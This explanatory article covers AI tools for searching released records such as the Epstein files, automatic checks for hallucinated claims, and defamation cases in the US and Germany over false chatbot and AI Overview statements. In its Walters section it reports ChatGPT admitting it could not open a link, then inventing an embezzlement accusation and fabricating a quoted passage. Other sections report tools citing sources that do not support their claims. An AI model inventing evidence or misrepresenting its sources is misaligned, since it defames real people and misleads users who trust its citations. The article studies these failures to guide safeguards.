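When the Justice Department released the main batch on January 30, 2026, the newspaper first relied on the department's own search page. An editor on the newspaper's AI team quickly wrote software that ran the searches and copied the results into a spreadsheet with links to the documents. Reporters shared the work of checking them.

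The newspaper also loaded the files into its own system, which could search by meaning as well as by keyword. AI tagged documents by subject and extracted text from images, audio and video. Mistakes at this stage are fairly harmless to the people in the files, because a wrong tag may hide a relevant document or waste a reporter's time but doesn't produce a claim about them.

*Epstein Files Engine*, a paper by Times staff, describes the next tool, which did write sentences. An LLM turned a reporter's question into database queries and ran them on three collections: the Epstein releases, the newspaper's archive, and other outlets' headlines about Epstein. It then wrote a report with citations. A reporter could type only a name and learn what the files contained about that person and how much of it was new.

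In the paper's example, the query searches for pages that contain the name or a variant of it. Because it only matches text, it would return pages about everyone with that name and miss any page where OCR had changed the name. The reporter has to notice both problems.

The Engine also had to deal with pages that the department had released more than once. For two pages with both text and an image, the Times calculated a similarity score:

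s = (s_text + s_vis + 1) / 3

Here s_text measures how close the pages are in meaning, and s_vis how alike they look. The software flagged a page as a duplicate if s was at least 0.92, so the two similarities had to add up to at least 1.76 out of 2. After a later test on 400 labelled pairs, the staff estimated that the method caught 86% of true duplicates, but only 28% of the pages it flagged were true duplicates. Many of the other flagged pages were copies with different redactions, or the same form filled in on different dates.

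The example query leaves out flagged pages. That suits a reporter looking for news, but it could hide a visitor log that clears someone. Anyone checking an accusation should search those pages too.

After the Engine wrote its report, the reporter opened the cited documents, read each mention in context and did further reporting. The Times told its reporters not to trust the Engine's statistics, to treat its reports as fallible, and to verify every finding against the documents. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that journalists also had to complete training in legal standards before they got access. The newspaper's award entry, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism* (Online Journalism Awards), likewise says that the output of all its AI tools is to be treated as a lead, not a fact.

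Because a record can itself be false, reporters also look for evidence elsewhere. If an email mentions a meeting, they might check whether flight logs show both people in the same city. None of the automatic checks described below can do this, because they only compare an answer with the files.

By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked the Engine about 4,500 questions. The staff counted roughly 60 detailed reports, at least 20 of which contributed to published stories. They write that most leads failed verification, and that many abandoned queries concerned living people and unproven allegations. They don't say how many leads failed because the Engine was wrong, rather than because a claim was unproven or already known, so these figures don't give an error rate.

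The method is also slow. After two weeks, about two dozen journalists had reviewed around 3% of the files, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*. But checking one claim takes far less work than reading an archive, and people without a newsroom can do it. Bellingcat's online community of roughly 40,000 members has a channel for the Epstein files. The community's rules ban speculation and require members to link directly to the source of everything they share, the Reuters Institute reports. Guardian journalists who see a screenshot of an email on social media start by finding the original document.

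### What software can check

Tool builders can add several automatic checks, each of which would miss something in the false answer about Robert Hale, the invented journalist.

**A citation for every sentence.** The builder can tell the LLM to cite a page for each sentence and have software reject any sentence without one. Even Google's AI answers don't always cite a source. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found no citation in 327 of 3,481 answers to medical questions (9%). These tended to be answers to longer, more complex and riskier questions, where a reader most needs a source. Citations may help explain why NotebookLM made fewer errors than its rivals in the TikTok study. But the rule doesn't check whether the source supports the sentence, and the false answer about Hale cited two genuine documents.

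Ordinary software can check a quotation by searching the cited page for its exact words. This takes little computing power and catches made-up quotations. Requiring a perfect match would also reject genuine quotations that OCR has garbled, so a builder may allow small differences. But "Mr Hale was at the villa in June" differs from the original page by only one character in 32, so a matcher that accepts 95% similarity would let the wrong name through, even with a perfect transcript. An exact match can mislead too. The words "he took money from the safe" do appear in the interview, but the housekeeper was repeating what the cook had told her. Showing the whole paragraph around each quotation would help with this.

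To avoid confusing people with similar names, a builder can give each person a separate record, with details such as an email address, employer or date of birth, and attach a page to it only if those details match. The entry for "R. Hale" would then stay unassigned. This should work well for emails, because an address usually belongs to one person, but it works badly for a log that gives only an initial. A wrong match is worse than no match, because every later answer about that person will draw on the wrong page.

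Telling a system to refuse when evidence is thin can take just one sentence, as Mohammadi's instruction shows, though it helps less when a passage is misleading. The refusal also needs careful wording, because "there is no record of this" makes a claim about the whole archive, while "I found no record of this" describes only the search.

**A second model.** Another model can read each claim beside its source and decide whether the source supports it. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, trained a small model to do this and to justify each decision with evidence from the document. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates:

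balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

HalluGuard scored 84.0% on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. It averaged 75.7% across a wider set of tests, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o. Its scores ranged from 89.3% on one test to 60.0% on another that used experts' questions, and guessing would score 50% on any of them.

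Most flags from a checker that scores 76% may be false, because most claims in a decent answer are supported. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the checker is right about 76% of claims of each kind. It catches 38 of the 50 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 228 of the 950 supported ones, so about 86% of its flags are false. The builder can pay someone to review all 266 flags, or let software change the answers without review.

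### A test of automatic repair

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the second option on RAGTruth. A first model flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as faulty. People had marked 740 of those as containing hallucinations, and the model missed another 203 faulty answers. Software then split the flagged answers into 7,926 separate claims, and a second model said whether the source supported each one. Its score compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no":

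P(support) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

For claims that scored below 0.5, the researchers compared three repairs: deleting the claim, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. One answer stated that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source mentioned only the possible prison sentence. Deletion removed the whole claim, while the rewrite kept "She could face 15 years in prison."

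Three LLMs judged the answers before and after repair. After rewriting, the share of answers judged to contain a hallucination fell by 28, 21 or 1.5 percentage points, depending on the judge. Deletion led to larger falls of 39, 26 and 4 points.

| Judge | Faulty before repair | Faulty after rewriting | Faulty after deletion | Sound answers it recognised as sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 65.2% | 54.4% | 25.6% |
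| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 70.5% | 65.3% | 21.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 95.0% | 2.3% |

The judges read the same answers, so the differences come from the judges. Their figures are unreliable because, as the last column shows, all three called most of the answers faulty that people had marked as free of hallucinations. Gemma called nearly everything faulty, which left little room for improvement.

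All three judges still ranked the repair methods in the same order, with deletion first. Automatic judging may therefore be good enough to compare two versions of a tool, but it can't establish how often either is wrong. If a company says it cut hallucinations by 28 points, a buyer should ask which model did the judging and whether people checked a sample. The models in this study were old by late 2026, and newer ones may match human judgments more closely, but a builder would have to test that on its own records.

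The repairs also damaged good text. The claim checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims that the researchers could check against human annotations, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. As a result, the software edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had marked as sound. Deletion kept 64% of the text on average, and rewriting kept 80%. In one case, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu.

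Deleting the wrong sentence from an answer could harm someone named in a police file more than deleting nothing. Suppose an answer says, "The housekeeper repeated an accusation against Hall. She added that the owner later found the money." If a checker wrongly removes the second sentence, the first is still faithful to the record but much more damaging to Hall. Mulakkayala and colleagues similarly point out that a system can always improve its hallucination score by deleting more of the answer.

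### Few people open the sources

The best evidence on how people ordinarily use AI search summaries comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of their visits to those pages. Pew first published the results in *Google users are less likely to click on links*. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller statistical analysis.

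People also clicked on ordinary results less often when the page had a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. These differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the wording of the search and each user's habits, though an observational study can't show that the summaries caused them. Many searches are also trivial, and someone who reads that a neighbour committed a crime may be more curious about the source than someone who wants a recipe.

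People check somewhat more in experiments, but still not often. In a randomised trial reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how far they trusted the answers. Some answers had no citations, some had relevant ones, and some had links chosen at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, but they trusted answers with relevant links most.

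Participants gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. Checking may have exposed weak sources, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. Either way, links can make a false answer more convincing to the majority who don't open them.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Despite being given that task, the students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate for any of the chatbots. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students can't represent the public, but the result fits the larger studies. Builders shouldn't count on readers to find a tool's errors. They could show the relevant part of the scanned page beside the answer so that nobody has to click to see it.

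### Specific warnings look more promising

Many search tools carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice and act on errors, and reports that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In another, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the false claims they read.

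*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that a repeated disclaimer may fail because people stop noticing it, or because they take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Both explanations are plausible, but a builder would need to test them on its own users.

Warnings about where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three different kinds of task in one set of experiments covered by Blanchard and colleagues. The review also found that explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while visible inconsistencies and sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. The result for sources only partly conflicts with Ding and colleagues' finding that links raise trust, because sources can help people who read them and still mislead people who only see that they exist.

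A search tool for records could show equally specific warnings beside its answer about Hale, such as "This log gives only an initial" or "The speaker is repeating what someone else said." The software would first have to detect those problems, and nobody appears to have tested such warnings on police or court files.

### Who can make each check

Tool builders can make most of the automatic checks cheaply, because they control the transcript, the search and the answer. A company that provides the model and also runs the search tool can do the same, and a Munich court took the view that Google could compare its AI answers with their sources. The agency can make fewer checks, but correcting a page can improve every tool that downloads the new version. Users who publish need to check only the claims they plan to repeat, which they can do by reading the page and looking for evidence elsewhere.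 The costs below are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Check | Releasing agency | Model provider | Tool builder | Publishing user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the transcript with the page | High for a whole archive | Possible only if it receives the page images | High for a whole archive, moderate for a sample | A few minutes per page |
| Cite a page for every sentence | Low: keep page addresses stable | Low: build citations into its products | Low: reject sentences without a citation | A few minutes to open the links |
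| Match quotations to the page | Doesn't see the answer | Low, if it has the source text | Very low: ordinary text search | A minute or two per quotation |
| Test claims with a second model | Doesn't see the answer | Moderate: extra computing for every answer | Moderate: about nine claims per answer in the repair study, plus human review of flags | Low, but reading the page is better |
| Keep people with similar names apart | Moderate where it knows who is who, but privacy may limit what it can publish | Rarely possible without the full records | High: people must review doubtful matches | Hours of research for one person |
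| Refuse when evidence is thin | Doesn't write the answer | High: retraining, but all its customers benefit | Very low for an instruction, moderate with proper testing | Nothing: don't publish the claim |
| Look for evidence outside the files | High: it would have to investigate each tip | Impractical for every answer | Impractical for every answer | Hours or days per claim |

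## When is the AI company liable in the United States?

In the United States, an AI company isn't automatically liable for a false answer it could have caught. The person harmed usually has to sue for defamation. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have awarded damages against an AI company for a false statement its software made about someone. OpenAI won a Georgia case whose facts were unusually favorable to it. Google failed to get a Delaware case dismissed at the first stage, but that ruling didn't decide whether Google was liable.

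There are few other cases to go on. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who keeps a count of them, reported the eighth and ninth in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). One earlier suit, against Meta, settled in August 2025 before any court ruled on it. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's review of the first cases, finds that plaintiffs are struggling, especially where the company used disclaimers or the plaintiff couldn't prove harm.

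### What the plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is mostly state law, so its elements vary slightly by state. In Georgia, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a plaintiff must show a false statement of fact published to a third party, the required degree of fault, and a right to damages. Delaware courts list five elements: a defamatory statement, publication to a third party, reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury to the plaintiff.

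Publication here means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject, so a chat answer that only one user reads can count. If Robert Hale, the invented journalist, typed his own name into a search tool and nobody else saw the false answer, he would have no claim.

The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether the plaintiff is a public figure. A private person generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The proof of actual malice must be "clear and convincing", which is more than the usual "more likely than not". Some people are public figures only on the subjects they are known for. The Supreme Court set the actual malice standard in *New York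 Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, and in mid-2026 it declined to hear an appeal seeking to overturn it, Techdirt reported.

Fault also affects how much a plaintiff can recover. If the statement concerns a public controversy, even a private person must prove actual malice to get punitive damages or presumed damages (those awarded without proof of harm). Almost any accusation based on the Epstein files would concern a public controversy. A former assistant or a pilot who could prove only negligence would therefore need evidence of actual harm, such as a lost job or serious distress.

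Actual malice is a state of mind, and the plaintiff has to prove that the people responsible for the publication had it. At a newspaper, a reporter wrote the sentence and an editor probably read it, but nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does. It is hard to see how anyone there could know that a particular answer was false unless someone had already complained about it, so several of these cases depend on what the plaintiff told the company and when.

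### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed in a social media post can usually sue the person who wrote it, but not the platform. A company loses this protection for information it helped create or develop.

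The best precedent for the AI companies may be *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016. A Google search result showed an extract from a list of Texas court cases. The extract ran the end of one entry into the start of the next, so words about indecency with a child appeared just before the plaintiff's name. He had no connection to the indecency case. The court held that Section 230 protected Google, because another site had provided the text and Google had only edited it automatically. An AI company could argue that a RAG answer is a longer version of such an extract, because the Justice Department provided the documents and the software only selected and condensed them.

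A search extract copies words, whereas an LLM writes new ones. The false sentence about Robert Hale, for example, appears in none of the three records. Courts have often asked whether a company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. For a records tool, the answer would depend on where the falsehood came from. If the tool accurately quotes a caller's false tip, the falsehood came from the caller. If it omits that the accusation came from a caller and states it as fact, at least part of the falsehood comes from the software.

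Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't protect generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Their statements don't bind courts. Volokh also holds that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content, in *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026). This seems the better reading for claims that no source document contains.

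No US court appears to have decided the question in a defamation case, partly because the companies haven't pressed it. OpenAI's brief in Georgia cites only Georgia statutes, and Google's motion in Delaware relied on other arguments. The companies could still raise it in future cases.

### The Georgia case: Walters v. OpenAI

The first of these cases to reach judgment began with a request to summarise a court document. Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and in 2023 he was on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued Washington state's attorney general, accusing his office of violating the foundation's rights during an investigation. Riehl received a press release about the suit with a link to the complaint.

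He first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then started a new chat, gave it only the complaint's web address, and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and couldn't read documents. It also gave a cutoff date for its knowledge, which was before the suit began.

Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually gave him a summary. It falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation as its treasurer and chief financial officer. According to Walters's own court complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he had never held either post, and the real lawsuit had nothing to do with financial accounting. When Riehl asked for the part of the document about Walters, ChatGPT answered "Certainly" and made up a passage.

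In the first chat, the model had the text of the complaint to work from, while in the second it had a web address that contained little more than the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint". This is an extreme version of the missing page in the Hale example, and ChatGPT had even told Riehl that the page was missing.

Riehl had known Walters for more than a decade. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it. He and Walters later tried to make ChatGPT repeat the error, but OpenAI stated in its brief that there is no evidence it ever did.

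Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in a one-paragraph order that gave no reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). On May 19, 2025, after both sides had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), lists three grounds for the decision.

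**The answer wasn't defamatory.** Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken ChatGPT's answer that way. ChatGPT had replied that it couldn't open the link, and there was a warning below the text box that it might "produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had seen it give fictional answers before, and he didn't believe this one.

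**OpenAI wasn't at fault.** Walters gave the court no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters didn't call anyone to rebut this. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate was itself negligent. Cason rejected that argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, no matter how much care it took. She also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. He couldn't, because nobody at OpenAI had known about the answer.

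Walters testified that the answer hadn't harmed him and that he wasn't seeking compensation for any harm. He also couldn't get punitive damages, because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a correction first and he had never asked OpenAI for one.

### Would OpenAI have won if the user had believed it?

Suppose a recruiter asks a records tool about Robert Hale, who has applied for a job. The tool gives the false answer about the safe, with links to the interview and the visitor log. The recruiter has never seen the tool make a mistake, doesn't open the links, and rejects Hale.

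A court would find it much harder to conclude that nobody could reasonably have believed the answer. Riehl had the real complaint and knew the man it supposedly accused, but the recruiter has neither advantage. Riehl had also received a message from ChatGPT that it couldn't read the document, whereas this tool read the documents and linked to them. The only remaining support for that conclusion is the general notice that AI can make mistakes.

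The recruiter's belief wouldn't help Hale prove negligence, because the ruling on negligence doesn't depend on the user. He would need an expert, who could now point to cheap safeguards, such as matching quotations to the cited page and telling the model to answer only from the records. A company that skipped them would find it harder to show that it had been careful. But a company that only supplied the model for another firm's search tool could argue that the checks were that firm's job.

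The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes a problem with judging care by industry practice. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard and will probably always meet it, while a smaller company may not. If every company omits a check, that check could also look optional, even if it works well.

The finding on damages would change the most, because Hale has lost a job, which is the kind of harm Walters said he hadn't suffered. But Hale has to find out why, and employers rarely explain a rejection in detail. The recruiter also may not have kept the AI's answer.

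A Georgia trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one relied on the user being experienced and the plaintiff admitting he was unharmed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) likewise advised that the decision reassures developers only on narrow grounds.

### The Delaware case: Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, complained to Google repeatedly before he sued. In December 2023 he learned that its chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee began corresponding with him. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department later received written notices from him dated July 31 and August 12, 2025.

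His suit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August 14 and October 17, 2025, all after those notices. They include claims that he committed sexual assault, had a criminal record, and shot a man in the leg. Four are claims that he was at the US Capitol riot on January 6, 2021. Starbuck says all 22 are false and that the tools made up sources for them. Google doesn't claim that any of them is true.

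On July 24, Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, largely because a judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

| Google's argument | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Starbuck hasn't identified who received the 22 statements | He doesn't have to name recipients yet, and he described two people who had asked him about similar claims |
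| A chatbot's statement that it had misinformed 2,843,917 users is unreliable, since Starbuck himself says the software makes things up | The figure could be true |
| Disclaimers mean that no reasonable user would have relied on the answers | The complaint doesn't contain the disclaimers, and nothing yet shows which users saw them |
| The two notices don't show malice, because their contents are unknown and they went to lawyers rather than engineers | They may have listed the same claims, and the legal department may include people responsible for the answers |
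| Starbuck hasn't shown damage, which Tennessee law requires | Emotional distress is enough, and he described it |

Google relied heavily on the Georgia ruling, but Adams found that it didn't fit Starbuck's case. Cason had decided after seeing the evidence, including proof of the warnings that Riehl received, while Adams had no such evidence. Delaware also doesn't require proof that the reader believed the statement. Unlike Walters, who sued OpenAI, Starbuck had complained to the company before suing and alleged that it had deliberately engineered its AI to defame him.

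That last allegation rests on a chatbot's "admission" of deliberate bias, and the figure of 2,843,917 users also comes from a chatbot. Both statements are probably hallucinations, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to its developers' motives or to a count of its answers to other users. Adams accepted them only as possibilities that the evidence could later disprove.

The standard for surviving a motion to dismiss was low. Delaware courts ask whether success is reasonably conceivable, which is closer to "possible" than to the "plausible" that federal courts require, so a federal judge might have dismissed the same complaint. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss but later lost.

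Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Adams analysed the case on that basis without deciding whether such claims are viable. Google can still argue later that an LLM's answer isn't the company's statement. There appears to have been no further ruling by early December.

The notices may be Starbuck's best evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggested that continuing to publish the statements after executives and lawyers knew about them might be enough to show actual malice. But an LLM writes a new answer each time. If Starbuck told Google that he hadn't been at the Capitol riot, Google knew that claim was false but didn't necessarily know that the software would later invent a shooting. Starbuck could reply that a company is reckless if it knows its software keeps inventing crimes about one man and still lets it answer questions about him.

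It is also unclear what Google could have done. Microsoft's fix for the false accusations against Martin Bernklau lasted only a few days. A company could block all answers about a person, but that would remove accurate information too and could affect everyone with the same name. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no rule requiring Starbuck to do so at this stage. At trial, the cost and reliability of a fix would matter a good deal.

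### Do disclaimers protect the company?

Context affects whether a statement is defamatory. Readers don't take satire as fact, and AI companies argue that users treat chatbots with similar caution. In an Illinois case, a man who sued Google says that an AI Overview, a summary shown above its search results, falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Google told the federal judge that ordinary users wouldn't believe AI Overviews convey facts, because of the disclaimers, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). No decision appears to have been reported.

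Walters's lawyers answered this well by comparing OpenAI to "the neighborhood gossip" who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway, as Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports. A newspaper couldn't print false accusations every day and escape liability with a front-page notice that some articles may be wrong. Google's position is also awkward because Google puts these summaries at the top of the page expecting people to use them.

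Cason found that the disclaimers made it less reasonable to believe the answer, and she also counted them as evidence of OpenAI's care. Her ruling doesn't establish that disclaimers alone defeat liability, because Riehl had much more than a general notice to warn him. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough, this whole category of lawsuit is moot.

Specific warnings deserve more weight than general ones. A user who reads "I can't open this link" can tell that the summary that follows isn't based on the document. "AI can make mistakes" appears beside every answer, true or false, and the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed suggest that it does little to change what people believe. A notice also protects nobody once a user copies the accusation into an email without it.

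### A lawsuit that never happened

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, had customers who apparently believed the AI's answer. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts. Former customers said they had backed out after Google searches returned a claim that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The claim was false, and the government had never sued Wolf River.

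The company sued Google in March 2025. It says that AI Overviews cited numerous sources for the claim and that none of them contained it. The links under the answer about Robert Hale had the same fault. Software can check for this fault, so negligence may be easier to show in this case than it was in Georgia.

In March 2025 one customer ended a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the information was false. This suggests that a prompt denial doesn't always undo the damage. The Georgia court thought a radio host could make such a denial to his large audience.

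The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of financial loss. The size of that loss is uncertain. Wolf River put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million, and three months later estimated its total damages at about $110 million to $210 million. Google will probably argue that some customers cancelled for other reasons.

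So far the courts have ruled only on where to hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court in June 2025, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The case appears to still be pending there. If it goes to trial, jurors could give the first real answer on how an ordinary customer understands a disclaimer.

### Two men named Battle

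Jeffery Battle is a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor. Jeffrey Leon Battle was convicted of trying to join the Taliban shortly after the September 11 attacks. Microsoft's search engine Bing combined the two men, so its summary of the professor's career also described a prison sentence for levying war against the United States, a crime he had not committed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* reports that running the search produced the same error.

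The summary linked to a Wikipedia page about the other man, whose first name is spelled differently and who has a middle name. A careful reader could have detected the mismatch, but so could software that kept a separate record for each person. Section 230 would be hard to apply here because no source had claimed that the two were the same man.

A court may never rule on any of this. On October 23, 2024, a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration and paused the lawsuit, according to *AI and your business libel risks* by the law firm BCLP. Arbitration is private, and BCLP warns that the outcome may never become known. No public result appears to have emerged since.

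Arbitration usually depends on an agreement between the two sides. AI companies often include one in their terms of use, so a person with an account may have given up the right to go to court before the software produces any text about them. Someone who has never used the company's services is in a better position to object to arbitration.

### An accusation that became a court finding

The suits that Volokh reported in June 2026 are the closest to an ordinary error in searching records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of selling crypto assets without registering the offering and of misleading investors. A federal court found that he had broken the registration rules, but didn't find that he had committed fraud, because the facts were in dispute. He then settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations and paid a $100,000 penalty.

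Grybniak sued Google and X over AI answers stating that a federal court had ruled he committed securities fraud. No court had found that. He says the answers continued after he told both companies about the error. Volokh notes that Grok's answer seems to be correct in attributing the fraud claim to the SEC and wrong only in adding "a federal court ruling".

This is attribution loss. Every document was genuine, and the answer differed from them by a few words. The SEC's press release described the fraud allegations and the court's ruling on registration a paragraph apart, and an LLM that condensed them into one sentence could easily attach the ruling to the wrong accusation.

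Courts have long dealt with this kind of error in suits against newspapers for overstating what a document contains. They usually ask whether the substance of the statement was true, and ignore small inaccuracies. Google and X could argue that the inaccuracy here is small, since the SEC did accuse Grybniak of fraud and he accepted a judgment against him. Grybniak could reply that a court's finding, unlike an accusation, means that a judge or jury has weighed the evidence. The companies might also claim the fair report privilege, which protects fair and accurate accounts of official records, but they would first have to show that the answers were accurate.

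## When is the AI company liable in Europe?

German courts have ordered AI companies to stop repeating false answers about a person or business, without requiring proof that the company was careless. In several of these cases, the courts treated the AI's answer as the company's own statement. But these are provisional orders from lower courts, and none awarded damages. EU data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, but the best-known complaint about a false chatbot answer appears to be undecided after more than 20 months.

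### Publishers mistaken for scammers

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam". Google's search box suggested that word to people who typed the shop's name. An AI Overview above the results began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices, trapped customers in subscriptions, and often changed its name to make itself hard to trace. It also advised readers to find a lawyer if they received demands for payment. Six days later, a second overview added that people had received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many of them couldn't remember.

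The accusations were false. Google's software had confused the publishing house and a subsidiary with unrelated firms. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about someone else and never mentioned the publishers.

The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that email address, and referred the lawyer to an online form. The lawyer submitted the form, but a search on February 10 still produced much the same text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. By then the publishers wanted a court order. On May 28, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

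The court relied on a rule of German civil law that lets people demand an end to a violation of their rights, including harm to their reputation. Companies have a similar right. The demand goes to the *Störer*, or "interferer". A direct interferer causes the violation, while an indirect one contributes to someone else's, for example by linking to a defamatory page. Neither has to be at fault. In Georgia, Mark Walters lost partly because he couldn't show that OpenAI had been careless. The Munich publishers didn't have to show that about Google, but they got an order to stop rather than money, because German law generally requires fault for damages.

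### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

If Google was only an indirect interferer, it could claim the protection German courts give search engines. The court gave three main reasons for holding Google directly responsible.

The court began with the overview's wording and structure. A list of links shows what other people have written, but the overview answered the question, sorted the features of the supposed scam under a heading, and finished with advice. None of the cited pages had arranged the material that way. The court held Google responsible for the text because Google had introduced the AI and only Google had influence over its algorithms.

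The court gave the most weight to the claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of frequent name changes. According to PPC Land, the German publishers' and booksellers' association confirmed in an affidavit that no such connection existed. Google offered no real evidence to the contrary.

The last reason was that the publishers had no one else to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never accused them of anything. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

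All three reasons apply to the invented answer about Robert Hale. Software generated the sentence, no record accused him, and he would have no claim against the housekeeper, who was talking about Mr Hall.

A false accusation that is actually in the files is a harder case, because the person who made it can, at least in theory, be sued. The judgment still helps the accused somewhat. Google had pointed to genuine customer reviews complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court answered that complaints by unknown users don't show that a claim is true, and that Google had adopted the claims by restating them in its own words. By this reasoning, a company whose tool turns "a caller accused the neighbour" into "the neighbour committed the crime" would be responsible for the second statement. It might also have to prove it, because German law puts that burden on whoever makes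 a damaging factual claim.

The court classed some of the statements as opinions, including the claim that the company was known for dubious practices. German law protects even badly reasoned opinions, but gives them less weight when they are based on false facts. The court added that this opinion came from an algorithm rather than from anyone's conviction, so Google's interest in it was mainly commercial. A company therefore couldn't count on avoiding liability in Germany by calling its AI's accusation an "assessment", as Jikipedia did with its lists of crimes people might have committed.

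### "Users can check the links"

Google argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check, so they would understand that the information came from other sites and that Google wasn't vouching for it.

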